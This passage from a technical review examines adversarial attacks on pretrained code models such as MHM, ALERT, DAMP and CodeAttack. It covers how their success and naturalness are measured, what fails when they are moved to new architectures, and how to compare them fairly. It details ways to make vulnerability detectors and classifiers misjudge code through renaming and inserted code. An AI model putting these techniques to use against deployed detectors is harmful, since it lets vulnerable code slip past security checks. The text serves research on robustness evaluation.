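Most automatic measures of quality compare the altered program with the original. Mu and colleagues tested seven measures against human ratings of adversarial examples from four renaming attacks. The last column below shows the average of three correlation coefficients, where 0 means no relation to the ratings. Lower scores are better on the first three measures and perplexity, so for these a negative correlation indicates agreement with the ratings.

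| Measure | What it calculates | What it misses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier change rate (ICR) | renamed identifiers ÷ all identifiers | whether the new names make sense | −0.21 |
| Token change rate (TCR) | changed tokens ÷ all tokens | how noticeable each change is | −0.30 |
| Average edit distance (AED) | characters added, deleted or replaced | what the names mean | −0.44 |
| Average code similarity (ACS) | cosine similarity of the two programs' vectors | details that the vectors don't capture | 0.44 |
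| CodeBERTScore | similarity of token vectors | details that the vectors don't capture | 0.44 |
| CodeBLEU | shared word sequences, syntax and data flow | whether names fit, or the code compiles | 0.04 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the code is under a language model | whether a reader would object | −0.03 |

In the earlier Java program, renaming `count` to `nil` changes one of six local variables but four tokens. If the program had 100 tokens, the change rates would be about 17% for local variables and 4% for tokens. Both rates would be the same if the new name were `total` or `xqzzt`. ICR also stays at zero when an attack only inserts code. Edit distance has a different problem. Changing `buffer` to `queue` takes four edits, while changing it to the misspelling `bufger` takes one.

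Embedding similarity comes closer to measuring what code means, but its scores cover a narrow range. The versions of ALERT and BeamAttack that Du and colleagues tested averaged 0.9861 and 0.9871, a difference that would be hard to interpret even if it were statistically reliable. The measure can also favour attacks that use it in their search. For example, Strike ranks its structural edits by CodeBERT similarity, and Duan and colleagues use the same model to compute ACS.

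CodeBLEU is a poor measure of how natural new names are, perhaps because it compares structure as well as words, and renaming leaves the structure unchanged. Perplexity did no better in Mu and colleagues' tests, which weakens one common argument for naturalness. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) reports that its 11 transformations did not make code less natural, as measured by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. This result shows that the code remained predictable to a language model, but not that developers would accept it. However, Mu and colleagues tested only renaming, and perplexity may work better for other edits.

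Researchers usually calculate these measures on successful examples only, so each attack's average covers a different set of programs. An attack that succeeds only on programs where one small edit is enough will appear to change programs very little.

### Ratings by people and by language models

Human ratings measure naturalness more directly, but they depend on who the raters are and what they are shown. Participants in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* compared 450 pairs of programs without knowing which attack had produced each one, and rated CODA about as natural as ALERT. The 12 people in the study by Duan and colleagues rated CODA lower. Their agreement was 0.679 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

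Developers don't always agree on whether ordinary transformations are natural. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), five professional developers assessed each semantics-preserving transformation in a set. They judged only 58.8% of them natural and were split on about a fifth.

Language models can rate far more examples than people can. Mu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original and altered code and asked whether the new names suited their roles and looked like an experienced programmer's choice. It scored each example from 1 to 5. The average was 1.16 for MHM, 1.18 for WIR-Random (which ranks variables by importance and then tries random names) and 1.94 for ALERT. BeamAttack had the best average, 2.33, which contradicts the paper's statement that no attack scored above 2.

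ALERT's score is surprisingly low, since the four participants in the study by Yang and colleagues gave its examples an average of 3.95. The use of GPT-4 as a rater doesn't fully explain the difference. Mu and colleagues also asked six programmers to rate examples, and 90% of their ratings for ALERT were within one point of GPT-4's, so they must have rated most of its examples poorly too. The two studies also used different programs and instructions.

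GPT-4 agreed with the human raters less often when examples were harder to judge. It gave exactly the same score as they did on 86% of MHM's examples but only 49% of ALERT's. MHM's examples were easy to agree on because nearly all of them deserved a 1. The paper also treats Mann-Whitney p-values below 0.05 as evidence of consistency, although a low p-value in that test normally indicates that two sets of scores differ.

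Mu and colleagues then trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4's ratings. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings, better than any of the seven measures in the table. It can also rate a program without seeing the original. Judging by the paper's false-alarm rates, unaltered code from the three datasets averaged between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. A defender who flagged every program scoring 2 or less would wrongly flag between 4% and 9% of the clean ones.

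These judges look only at names. Their instructions are written for attacks that change nothing else, so a high score doesn't show that an inserted line looks natural or that the program still works.

### Whether the program still works

Validity is separate from naturalness. A name like `totalTotalTotalTotalTotal` is odd but harmless, while a change that reads well can break a program. There are four main ways to check validity, from weakest to strongest:

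1. **Parsing** checks the syntax. A parser rejects a missing bracket but accepts a variable that nobody declared.
2. **Compiling** also catches undeclared names and, in languages such as Java, mismatched types. It doesn't show whether the program's behaviour has changed.
3. **Passing tests** shows that the original and altered programs behave alike on the inputs tested.
4. **Proven equivalence** covers every possible input.

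Some of CodeAttack's examples fail even the first check. The attack may add or delete an operator, so it isn't limited to semantics-preserving transformations. Three people checked a sample of its output and found correct syntax in 70% of the C# examples, 60% of the Java examples and 76% of the Python examples. People still rated the code 4.14 out of 5 on average for understandability. In one C# example, CodeAttack changed the parameter `byte b` to `bytes b`. The result has a CodeBLEU score of 91.69 against the original, and most readers would understand it, but C# has no built-in type called `bytes`, so it won't compile unless the program defines one.

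Many attacks rely on transformations that should preserve behaviour by construction, but the code that applies them can contain mistakes. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) collected 39 published transformations for C and C++, checked each by hand, and found that 23 changed what the program did.

Tests can catch such mistakes, but only on the inputs they cover. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines two programs as equivalent if, for every input, they return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same external effects, and either both halt or both run forever. In practice, the paper checks whether both versions get the same results on a project's test suite. HogVul's faulty loop conversion would pass this check if no test reached the `continue` statement.

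Success rates are also less certain when some programs can't be run. When Duan and colleagues ran Strike's vulnerability examples, they excluded the roughly 12% for which they couldn't get a reliable result. Against CodeBERT, the success rate on the rest was 97.57% when the altered program also had to behave like the original. Counting every excluded function as a failure would lower the rate to about 86%, though the true rate is probably much closer to 97.57%.

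None of the attacks described so far includes a proof that its final programs are equivalent to the originals, though such proofs are possible for some restricted kinds of program.

### The 2023 comparison of five attacks

Du and colleagues applied most of these measures in what they describe as the first extensive study of attacks on pre-trained code models. They attacked one model of each main type: CodeBERT (encoder only), CodeGPT (decoder only) and PLBART (encoder and decoder). The tasks were clone detection, vulnerability detection in Java, and summarization of Java methods, with 4,000 test examples for each. The attacks made more than 100 million queries in total.

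They tested MHM, ALERT, ACCENT, WIR-Random and StyleTransfer. ACCENT chooses new names by cosine similarity. StyleTransfer was their own combination of structural edits from four earlier papers, such as swapping loop types, adding log statements and inserting dead code. This table averages the results over the three victims:

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization | Queries | Minutes |
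|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 45.6% | 37.3% | 90.6% | 1,614 | 4.4 |
| WIR-Random | 33.6% | 17.8% | 64.9% | 213 | 0.5 |
| ACCENT | 32.3% | 30.4% | 46.6% | 160 | 2.8 |
| ALERT | 10.1% | 8.8% | 42.2% | 1,946 | 4.3 |
| StyleTransfer | 0.5% | 18.9% | 17.0% | 446 | 14.7 |

The table only weakly supports Du and colleagues' conclusion that attacks with higher success rates generally need more queries. Across the five averages, the correlation between queries and success is about 0.13. MHM fits the pattern, but ALERT used the most queries and had the second-lowest average success rate, while WIR-Random succeeded nearly twice as often as ALERT with about a ninth of the queries. A single attack can even use fewer queries where it succeeds more often, because a successful search stops early. MHM needed 395 queries per program to reach a 93.8% success rate on CodeBERT's summaries, but 2,497 to reach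 29.7% on CodeGPT's vulnerability labels.

The evidence for a trade-off between success and naturalness is stronger. MHM and WIR-Random succeeded most often on average, but also changed the most identifiers and tokens and had the lowest embedding similarity. ALERT did best on three of the four quality measures, and ACCENT changed the smallest share of tokens. Du and colleagues suggest that random names may work well because they make a program unlike anything in the victim model's training data.

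StyleTransfer almost never worked on clone detection, perhaps because the victim models were trained on pairs of programs that already differed in similar ways. CodeGPT was the hardest model to fool in 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and task.

#### What later work changed

Later evidence mostly supports the ranking of the random-name attacks. In 2025, Mu and colleagues reran four renaming attacks on the same tasks and types of victim model, and MHM had the highest success rate in all nine tests. GPT-4 also rated random names as less natural than those chosen by ALERT or BeamAttack.

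The exact figures were less stable. MHM's success rate against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection was 57.1% in 2023 and 41.9% in the rerun, although both teams used the same benchmark. Each team trained its own victim models, which may explain the difference. ALERT's results varied even more between benchmarks. Yang and colleagues reported 53.62% success against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, while Du and colleagues found 4.23% on their main benchmark and 0.14% on another. Du and colleagues' CodeBERT got 98.7% of the labels right on the main benchmark before the attack, so it was probably harder to fool than the victim models in most other vulnerability tests.

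BeamAttack's advantage over ALERT also depended on the test. BeamAttack beat ALERT in all 18 comparisons in the 2023 study, but in only seven of nine in the rerun. When Duan and colleagues ran both attacks in 2026, ALERT did better on summarization and, by about four percentage points, on clone detection.

Newer attacks have also weakened the trade-offs. In that clone-detection test, Strike succeeded about twice as often as ALERT, with slightly higher embedding similarity (96.80% versus 96.45%). Strike's results show that StyleTransfer did poorly because of its particular set of edits and simple search. Structural changes can work much better when the attack fits them to the program and combines them with renaming.

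## Running an attack on an architecture it was not designed for

Researchers compare new attacks with older ones that were designed for earlier victim models. DAMP's victims built their input from whole names or single characters, MHM's were an LSTM and a syntax-tree network, and Imitator's were a random forest and an LSTM for C++ programs. Running these attacks on CodeBERT means transplanting them, or re-implementing each algorithm for a model, task or language it was not designed for. Transplanting takes more work than transferring adversarial examples, where the attacker only sends finished programs to another model. A transplanted attack has to search for adversarial examples again, and the search may depend on something that the new victim lacks.

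Papers rarely list these dependencies, because the original victim meets them all. The most common are:

| What the attack needs | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each name is one item in the model's vocabulary | code2vec | CodeBERT, which splits many names into pieces |
| Every edit reaches the model | short programs, if the tool rebuilds the input each time | programs over the length limit, or graphs saved before the edit |
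| The correct answer has a single probability | classifiers | models that write summaries or translations |
| The victim's base model can guess hidden tokens | CodeBERT | CodeGPT, which only predicts what comes next |
| The editing tools handle the language | Imitator on C++ | Imitator on Java or Python |
| The search settings suit the victim | DAMP on code2vec, with two steps | DAMP on GNN-FiLM, which needed ten |

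### One identifier in two models

If a variable name such as `index2dict` appeared in code2vec's training data, it has one row in the model's embedding table, and DAMP can compare it with every other name in the vocabulary after a single backward pass.

Other attacks can waste queries on names outside the victim model's vocabulary. As a possible defence, Yefet and colleagues trained versions of code2vec with smaller vocabularies, which replaced every name outside the vocabulary with the same unknown-word symbol. DAMP still succeeded on more than 93% of programs, because it only chooses names in the model's vocabulary. But if ALERT were run on such a model and 25 of its 30 candidates for a variable were outside the vocabulary, it would use 25 queries on inputs that are identical once the model replaces the names.

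CodeBERT uses byte-pair encoding, which keeps a fixed vocabulary of common character sequences and splits rarer words into them. In the example by Yang and colleagues, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. Suppose a function takes up 100 pieces in total and uses this name four times. The table shows what happens when an attack renames it, assuming that `table` is one piece and the long name is eight:

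| Name | Pieces for four occurrences | Length of the input | Code after the last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| `index2dict` | 12 | 100 | stays in place |
| `table` | 4 | 92 | moves 8 positions earlier |
| `qmp_async_cmd_handler` | 32 | 120 | moves 20 positions later |

In code2vec, all three versions have the same number of paths, and only the vector for the name differs. In CodeBERT, the rename also changes the length of the input and the position of every later token, so its prediction might change for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the name.

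This affects some attacks more than others. Yang and colleagues note that an extremely long name can change CodeBERT's output considerably because CodeBERT splits it into many pieces. MHM draws whole names from a list and can pick such a name by chance. ALERT swaps each piece for one other piece, so its candidates start out with the same number of pieces as the original name. This difference may partly explain why MHM does so well on transformers, but the evidence is thin. The RNNS experiments lifted their limits on length and meaning together, so we can't tell from them which limit mattered.

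#### Why the gradient step doesn't carry over directly

Yang and colleagues say that DAMP is not applicable to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, because it requires one-hot encoding and these models split names into pieces. That is true of DAMP's whole-name version, but a researcher could give each piece its own one-hot vector and estimate the gain from each possible replacement, as the attack on code search engines does. An untargeted attack would look for the pieces that raise the loss most, as in this invented example:

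| Current piece | Best replacement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| `index` | `file` | 0.9 |
| `2` | `to` | 0.4 |
| `dict` | `map` | 0.7 |

The new name is `filetomap`, with a total estimated gain of 2.0. But the attack has to write this name into the program as text, which the victim model then splits again, possibly into `file`, `tom` and `ap`. The gradient step didn't choose `tom` or `ap`, so the estimate of 2.0 would no longer apply.

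The gradient also gives no information about names with more or fewer pieces, because it only covers positions that already exist. Some combinations aren't legal names, such as those that start with a digit. Trying every combination is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces allows 125 trillion sequences across three positions, whereas DAMP on code2vec could score its whole vocabulary at once.

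An attack can solve these problems by splitting each candidate again before it queries the victim, or by testing several combinations instead of one. But each solution is a design decision that the attack in the DAMP paper did not require. If a piece-by-piece version of DAMP did badly on CodeBERT, one of these decisions could be the cause.

ALERT instead takes its candidates from a model that can fill a gap using the code on both sides. Yang and colleagues left models such as CodeGPT out of their experiments, partly because these models use only the preceding tokens. To attack CodeGPT, ALERT would have to take suggestions from another model, which may split names into tokens differently.

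### How DAMP moved from code2vec to graph networks

Yefet and colleagues also extended DAMP from code2vec to GGNN and GNN-FiLM. Both graph networks read names character by character, so the attack calculates gradients for each character. A name can be split into characters in only one way, so the characters can't regroup as subword pieces can.

They also had to change other parts of the experiment:

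| | code2vec | GGNN | GNN-FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | name a Java method | fill a gap in C# code | fill a gap in C# code |
| The attack chooses | a whole name | characters | characters |
| Names tried per step | 2 | 1 | not stated separately |
| Steps | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Untargeted success | 94.0% | 42.0% | 16.5% |

On the graph networks, the attack was also not allowed to rename the correct variable or the wrong one it wanted the model to choose. It had to change the model's answer by renaming something unrelated. The attack on code2vec had no such restriction.

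Yefet and colleagues say that DAMP needed ten steps on GNN-FiLM to come close to its success rate on the other models. Even with ten, it succeeded far less often than on GGNN. With only the two steps that worked on code2vec, its success rate on GNN-FiLM would probably have been even lower, and anyone who ran it that way might have concluded that DAMP was a weak attack.

The number of attempts was also small, at most six renamed programs on code2vec and three on GGNN. The random-character attack on GGNN therefore had only about three chances per program, so its low success rate is weak evidence of what random names could achieve with the hundreds of queries that black-box attacks normally use. Yefet and colleagues write that a wider or deeper search would help DAMP too, and that the whole search takes a few seconds at most.

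According to the paper, swapping statements or operators isn't differentiable, so DAMP's targeted attack can't use those edits on any of the three models. Better settings can't remove this limit on the extension.

### Inputs that the tool has to rebuild

Most of these victims need a program's text to be preprocessed before they can take it as input. Code2vec needs paths through a syntax tree, GGNN needs a graph, and GraphCodeBERT needs a list of variables and the data flow between them. After every edit, the attack has to rerun that preprocessing before it queries the victim.

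Failing to rebuild all of the model's inputs after an edit can make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose an attack renames `count` to `nil` and sends GraphCodeBERT the new text, but reuses the variable list saved from the original program. The tokens now contain `nil`, but the list still contains `count`. No real program would produce this input, and the model can still use the old name. The attack runs without errors, so the researcher sees only a low success rate.

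A correct rename doesn't change the data-flow edges, so a researcher who tests the tool only on renaming might not notice that it never rebuilds them. The mistake would matter more for an attack that inserts or reorders statements, because the model would receive a graph that lacks the new code.

#### Edits beyond the length limit

Transformers also have a maximum input length, and tokens beyond it never reach the model. Yang and colleagues set this limit to 512 tokens, the highest value available, for both of their victim models so that both would receive the same amount of each program.

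DAMP's dead-code variant puts its unused variable at the end of the method. That position works as well as any other against code2vec, which does not truncate a token sequence. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so in a 700-token function the new variable would be cut off, and every name the attack tried would give the same result. An attack on CodeBERT that kept DAMP's original position would fail on every function longer than the limit.

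Insertions can also push other code past the model's input limit. Suppose a 510-token function has a security hole in its last 20 tokens. GraphCodeAttack inserted 56 tokens on average in its vulnerability test on CodeBERT, and an insertion of that size near the top would move the hole past CodeBERT's 512-token limit. If the model then predicted "not vulnerable", the attack would count as a success under the usual definition, since the program still behaves the same. But this would not work on a model with a longer limit. A researcher can check for this effect by inserting the same number of neutral tokens instead, such as a comment, and seeing whether the prediction still changes.

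### Attacks that need a probability

MHM's rule for accepting a new name uses the probability of the correct label. A summarization model instead produces a probability for each token it writes. A natural replacement, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the correct summary, works badly with MHM's rule.

Suppose the correct summary has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.80. The product is about 0.012. A renaming then helps the model, raising each token to 0.85, and the product rises to about 0.039. MHM would accept this harmful step with probability

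(1 − 0.039) ÷ (1 − 0.012) ≈ 0.97

The search would accept almost every step and wander at random. Using the average probability per token instead gives (1 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.75, so the attack would reject a quarter of such steps. Either version could be reported as MHM on a summarization model, but only the second would get much guidance from the victim's scores.

MHM can work on code summarization, where it had the highest success rate in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*. But anyone who runs it on a model that writes text has to choose a score, which then becomes part of the attack.

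### CodeAttack: from English sentences to code

The change of target is larger for CodeAttack, because its basic method comes from attacks on English text. Jha and Reddy compare it with two of these attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. TextFooler finds the words that most affect a model's output and replaces them with synonyms, checking the part of speech and the similarity in meaning. BERT-Attack also replaces important words, but takes the replacements from the predictions of BERT, a language model for English.

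TextFooler and BERT-Attack have no rules for code. In a C# method that began `public override void WriteByte(byte b)`, TextFooler replaced the first three keywords with "audiences revoked canceling", and BERT-Attack replaced the method's name with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023), which introduced CODA, concludes that techniques from other domains don't apply to code because code has to follow strict rules of grammar and meaning. Jha and Reddy instead kept the general method and added rules for code.

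#### Finding a token and replacing it

CodeAttack is a black-box attack with access to the model's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. To rank the tokens of a program, it hides each one in turn and computes

influence(i) = sum of o(t) − sum of o′(t)

where o(t) is the logit for the output token at position t, and o′(t) is the same quantity after hiding input token i. Adding up the logits replaces the single class probability that ALERT uses.

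The sum also has a weakness, because hiding a token can change the length of the output. Suppose the model outputs six tokens with a logit of 10 each, but only five tokens with a logit of 10 each after an input token is hidden. The sum gives an influence of 60 − 50 = 10 even though the logit per token is unchanged, whereas an average would give zero.

The attack then replaces the highest-ranked tokens:

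1. Hide the token and ask CodeBERT for its 50 best guesses.
2. Remove guesses of the wrong kind. A keyword may only replace a keyword, an identifier an identifier, and a constant a constant. The new token may have one operator or bracket more or fewer than the old one.
3. Put a guess into the program and query the victim. Stop if the quality of the output has fallen far enough.
4. Otherwise continue with other guesses and tokens, changing at most 40% of the program and keeping its cosine similarity to the original at 0.5 or higher.

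As in attacks on English text, each replacement in the published algorithm changes the token at a single position. This works in a sentence, where the other words can stay as they are, but a program usually won't compile if a variable has a new name in its declaration and the old name everywhere else. The algorithm also allows a missing bracket, which can break the syntax.

CodeAttack's victim models accept broken code because they process it as a sequence of tokens. Jha and Reddy say that a model could avoid these adversarial examples by compiling or running the code first. A victim that needs a valid syntax tree, such as ASTNN, could reject many of them, so CodeAttack would probably be much less effective against it.

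The broken code may also help explain why CodeAttack affected GraphCodeBERT most on translation, lowering its quality score by 28.0 points, compared with 17.0 for CodeBERT and 12.3 for CodeT5. Jha and Reddy suggest that this is because GraphCodeBERT relies on the relations between identifiers, which CodeAttack disturbs. A correct renaming would leave those relations intact, so part of the effect may come from changes to what the program does.

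#### Results against TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Jha and Reddy tested all three attacks on three victims for each task. The victims were CodeT5, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, except that RoBERTa, a model for English, replaced GraphCodeBERT on summarization. The table averages the results for each task:

| Task | Success: TextFooler | Success: BERT-Attack | Success: CodeAttack | Queries: TextFooler | Queries: BERT-Attack | Queries: CodeAttack |
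|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# to Java translation | 38.7% | 80.1% | 95.0% | 84 | 210 | 28 |
| Java program repair | 73.1% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 62 | 207 | 27 |
| PHP summarization | 62.8% | 65.1% | 86.2% | 375 | 1,556 | 234 |

CodeAttack had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries on all nine victims. The query counts are surprisingly low, since ranking alone takes one query per token. Either the programs were very short or the counts exclude some of the ranking queries.

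The difference in damage was smaller. CodeAttack lowered the quality score most in six of the nine tests, and BERT-Attack did so in the other three. On translation, the average loss was 19.1 points for CodeAttack and 17.9 for BERT-Attack. But BERT-Attack needed many more changes. On program repair, it replaced more than 15 tokens per program, while CodeAttack replaced about two.

The comparison shows that code-specific rules help. It doesn't show that CodeAttack searches better than TextFooler or BERT-Attack, because the two older attacks had none of these rules. BERT-Attack also took its replacements from a model trained on English, while CodeAttack used CodeBERT. A careful adaptation would have given BERT-Attack CodeBERT's predictions and stopped TextFooler from replacing keywords. Either change might have reduced CodeAttack's advantage.

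Jha and Reddy tested reduced versions of CodeAttack on translation. Ranking tokens worked better than choosing them at random, so the summed logits are a useful guide. When the attack could change only operators, it succeeded less often but left the code closer to the original. Also allowing it to replace whole tokens raised the success rate again.

### MHM in new languages

The ALERT paper's use of MHM is the best-documented case of running a black-box attack on code models with an architecture it was not designed for. The original MHM handled only C and C++ programs. Yang and colleagues extended it to Python and Java and ran it on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

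The extension needs a tool that finds the variables an attack may rename. Yang and colleagues used tree-sitter, a parser generator that supports many languages, to build one for C, Python and Java. Their tool doesn't work for other languages such as Ruby. It picks only local variables that the snippet defines and initialises, and skips any that share a name with a field. It can still make mistakes, as ALERT's broken `println` call in the DIP paper shows.

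A tool written for one language may miss problems specific to another. In Python, renaming a function's parameter from `size` to `width` breaks any call that passes it by name, such as `f(size=3)`. Java has no such calls, so a tool written for Java wouldn't check for them. A dataset can also contain files in the wrong language. The authorship collection had 700 files that were supposed to be Python, but Yang and colleagues found that some were C++ and removed them, leaving 660. A Python parser might find no variables in a C++ file, and an attack could then count the file as a failure without having tried to rename anything.

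They also had to set an iteration limit for MHM, because its paper gives no standard one. They chose 100 after a small trial on about 137 C functions from the vulnerability test data, but applied that limit to all three tasks. Python programs with more variables may need a longer search.

The paper's checks on the victim models are better than most. GraphCodeBERT reached 97.36% accuracy on clone detection, compared with 97.3% in its original paper, and CodeBERT did slightly better on authorship than an earlier LSTM. These checks show that the victims were properly trained, but they don't test the new MHM code. Yang and colleagues don't report running that code on MHM's original LSTM and ASTNN victims, which would have shown whether it came close to the published 71.3% and 92.1%.

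The main results in the RNNS experiments are for MHM-NS, a version of MHM that also used ALERT's natural names, so its success rates don't measure MHM as originally designed. A reader who took them as MHM's strength on CodeBERT would probably underestimate the attack, because the original version did much better on authorship in the same experiments.

### What a transplant of Imitator would need

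Imitator's tree search would run on almost any victim that returns scores, but its transformations are much harder to port to another language. Of the 36 transformations, 14 change declarations and nine change how the program uses C and C++ libraries. Python has no `int` declarations to widen to `long` and no choice between `cout` and `printf`. Without replacements for these two families, a Python version would have at most 13 transformations left, and some of those add C++ includes or remove braces.

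The search would then choose from about 371,000 sequences of five edits instead of about 60 million. A low success rate for this version would mostly reflect the lost edits. A researcher could replace them with edits for Python, such as switching between a loop and a list comprehension.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem when they used Imitator as a baseline for SCAD. They attacked a random forest that used the same kinds of features as one of Imitator's original victims, and also used programs from Google Code Jam. With 204 programmers, the untargeted success rate was about ten percentage points below the original rate. Since the victim also had fewer training files, the result is close enough to suggest the attack was working.

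An attack's success also depends on the task. Imitator changes coding style, which authorship models use to identify the author. A vulnerability detector's output should depend less on whether a program uses `for` or `while`, so the attack could do badly against the detector even with a perfect set of tools.

### Claims that cover many architectures

Some attacks are designed to work on a wide range of victim models. In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) propose an attack that uses semantics-preserving transformations, and they describe it as general and highly effective against many kinds of code model. They also develop a theory of adversarial training for code, and a simple method based on it. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust.

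According to the paper's abstract, the attack is significantly more effective than the state of the art, whether or not the victims have defences. It also reports that the training method improved the robustness of every model evaluated by the widest margin. The abstract gives no success rates and doesn't name the competing attacks, so these claims can't be compared with the percentages for DAMP, MHM or Imitator.

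Transplanting attacks to other architectures matters more in a broad evaluation. Comparing a new attack with three older ones on five architectures means running the older attacks in up to 15 combinations of attack and victim, many of which may not have been tried before. The new attack has an advantage if its developers adapted it to all five architectures but put less effort into adapting the older attacks. Testing defences adds work, because a fair comparison requires rerunning each older attack's search on the defended model.

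### Telling a poor transplant from a weak attack

A low success rate can mean either that the attack is weak or that the new code has a bug. The most useful check is to reproduce the original result first, with the original victim model, data and settings. Suppose a new version of MHM succeeds on 20% of programs on CodeBERT. If the same code reaches about 70% on the original LSTM, it probably works, and the low rate is related to CodeBERT or the new task. If it reaches only 30% on the LSTM, the researcher should look for a bug before comparing MHM with other attacks.

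The ALERT figures in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* are an example of good agreement with the original ALERT paper. They are within half a percentage point of the original figures on five of the six victims and about two points lower on the sixth. Papers sometimes copy published figures instead of running the baseline again, so close agreement is evidence of working code only when the researchers ran the baseline themselves.

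The new parts, such as a Python parser or a score for summaries, need separate checks because reproducing the old result doesn't test them. A researcher can compare the victim's input, including any graph, before and after an edit. If many edits leave the input unchanged, the attack is wasting queries on names the model can't distinguish or on code past the length limit. The researcher can also count the programs in which the parser finds no variables and the candidates the tool discards as illegal. If the parser finds no variables in 200 of 1,000 programs and the attack succeeds on half of the rest, its success rate is 40% if the 200 count as failures and 50% if they are excluded.

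Another test is to replace the gradient's choices with random names. DAMP clearly beat random names on code2vec. If a piece-by-piece version on CodeBERT did no better than random names with the same number of tries, the gradient step would be contributing nothing. The cause could be a programming error or a real limit of the method on that model, and comparing a few estimated gains with the victim's actual change in loss would help to tell which. The researcher should also raise the number of steps or queries until the success rate stops improving, since the attack on GNN-FiLM needed ten steps.

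Results from other attacks can help to rule out explanations. On the main vulnerability benchmark in *An Extensive Study*, ALERT did far worse against CodeBERT than in its original paper. MHM, which also works by renaming, fooled the same victim on more than half of the programs, so the victim was clearly vulnerable to new names despite its high accuracy. The remaining explanations for ALERT's weaker result are its short list of natural candidate names and the code that ran it. Giving both attacks the same candidate names on this victim would test the first, and repeating ALERT's original experiment with that code would test the second.

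## What a fair comparison of attack strength requires

Even when every attack in a comparison runs correctly, one may win because it has a longer list of candidate names or makes more queries. Most papers compare complete attacks, so readers can't tell which part made the difference. The benchmark by Wen and colleagues separates renaming attacks into three parts: the candidate pool, the order in which the attack visits variables, and the search algorithm. It varies each part on four tasks and three victim models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5).

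### Changing one part at a time

The benchmark has three candidate pools. The random pool contains strings of random characters, such as `IXSfZ`. For the other two, CodeBERT suggests names from the surrounding code. The token-based pool keeps the 30 suggestions most similar to the original name, as ALERT does. The code-based pool keeps the 90 suggestions that least change the vector for the whole program.

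On functionality classification with CodeBERT, ALERT's success rate rose from 60.47% to 70.21% when only its pool changed. This 9.74-point gain is larger than the 6.8-point gap between greedy search and a genetic algorithm on the same victim. The 60.47% seems inconsistent with the paper's later results, where ALERT and greedy search alone both average 52.15% on this task over the three victims. Greedy search reached only 49.50% on CodeBERT, and ALERT starts with a greedy search, so the two sets of figures probably come from different settings. The pool has a similar effect in both, though, as the code-based pool raises ALERT's average by 11 points in the later results.

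This table shows success rates averaged over all tasks and victims:

| Search algorithm | Random names | Token-based names | Code-based names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.7% | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| Greedy, with scores recomputed after each change | 46.2% | 46.1% | 51.8% |
| Greedy, with RNNS's ranking of variables | 45.6% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| Beam search | 47.1% | 46.1% | 52.3% |
| CodeAttack's search | 23.6% | 46.0% | 50.4% |
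| Genetic algorithm | 53.2% | 49.3% | 53.5% |
| MHM | 45.6% | 38.0% | 37.2% |

With token-based names, the first five searches are within a point of one another. Switching to code-based names adds four to seven points for every search except MHM. But the code-based pool is also three times as large, and Wen and colleagues don't test a version cut down to 30 names, so the gain could come from better names or from more of them.

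The third row helps explain why RNNS beat ALERT by about 18 points in its own paper. Here, RNNS's ranking of variables does no better than ordinary greedy search. The benchmark leaves out its large collection of real names and the search direction it learns from earlier attempts, so most of the original lead probably came from those two parts.

The order in which an attack renames variables matters least. Wen and colleagues tried five orders with beam search, including a random one, and the average success rate varied by at most 2.04 points. The most successful order, which requires retesting replacement names after every change, used roughly three times as many queries as a ranking fixed in advance. Order might matter more under a tight query budget, when the attack can reach only a few variables.

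Averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for greedy search:

| Task | Random names | Token-based names | Code-based names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 50.6% | 52.1% | 62.8% |
| Clone detection | 3.7% | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| Functionality classification | 59.0% | 52.2% | 63.2% |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.4% | 61.2% | 66.1% |

Each of the three pools is the best on at least one task, so a paper that tested only one task could conclude that any of them is the best. Which search method does better also depends on the victim model. On vulnerability detection, greedy search beat the genetic algorithm by 54.6% to 41.1% on CodeBERT, but lost by 58.0% to 75.9% on GraphCodeBERT.

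Random names match or beat token-based names with five of the seven searches, but people notice them. The exceptions are greedy search with RNNS's ranking, where random names are only slightly behind, and CodeAttack's search, where they do far worse. Three developers rated altered programs from the authorship task as natural, unnatural or hard to judge, and Wen and colleagues converted the ratings into a detection rate. The rate was 97% to 100% for random names, 21% to 35% for code-based names and 6% to 10% for token-based names. The code-based pool's higher success than the token-based pool therefore comes with less natural code. If one attack draws names from the code-based pool and another from the token-based pool, the first has an unfair advantage because its names meet a looser standard of naturalness.

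### Checking the query counts

The benchmark's query counts look impossibly high. With token-based names, greedy search averages 24,916 queries and the genetic algorithm 155,205. MHM averages 224,739 on clone detection with CodeBERT, whereas *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* reports 1,884 for the same attack, task and type of victim model. Both studies limit MHM to 100 iterations. At 30 candidate names per iteration, that would take only about 3,000 queries.

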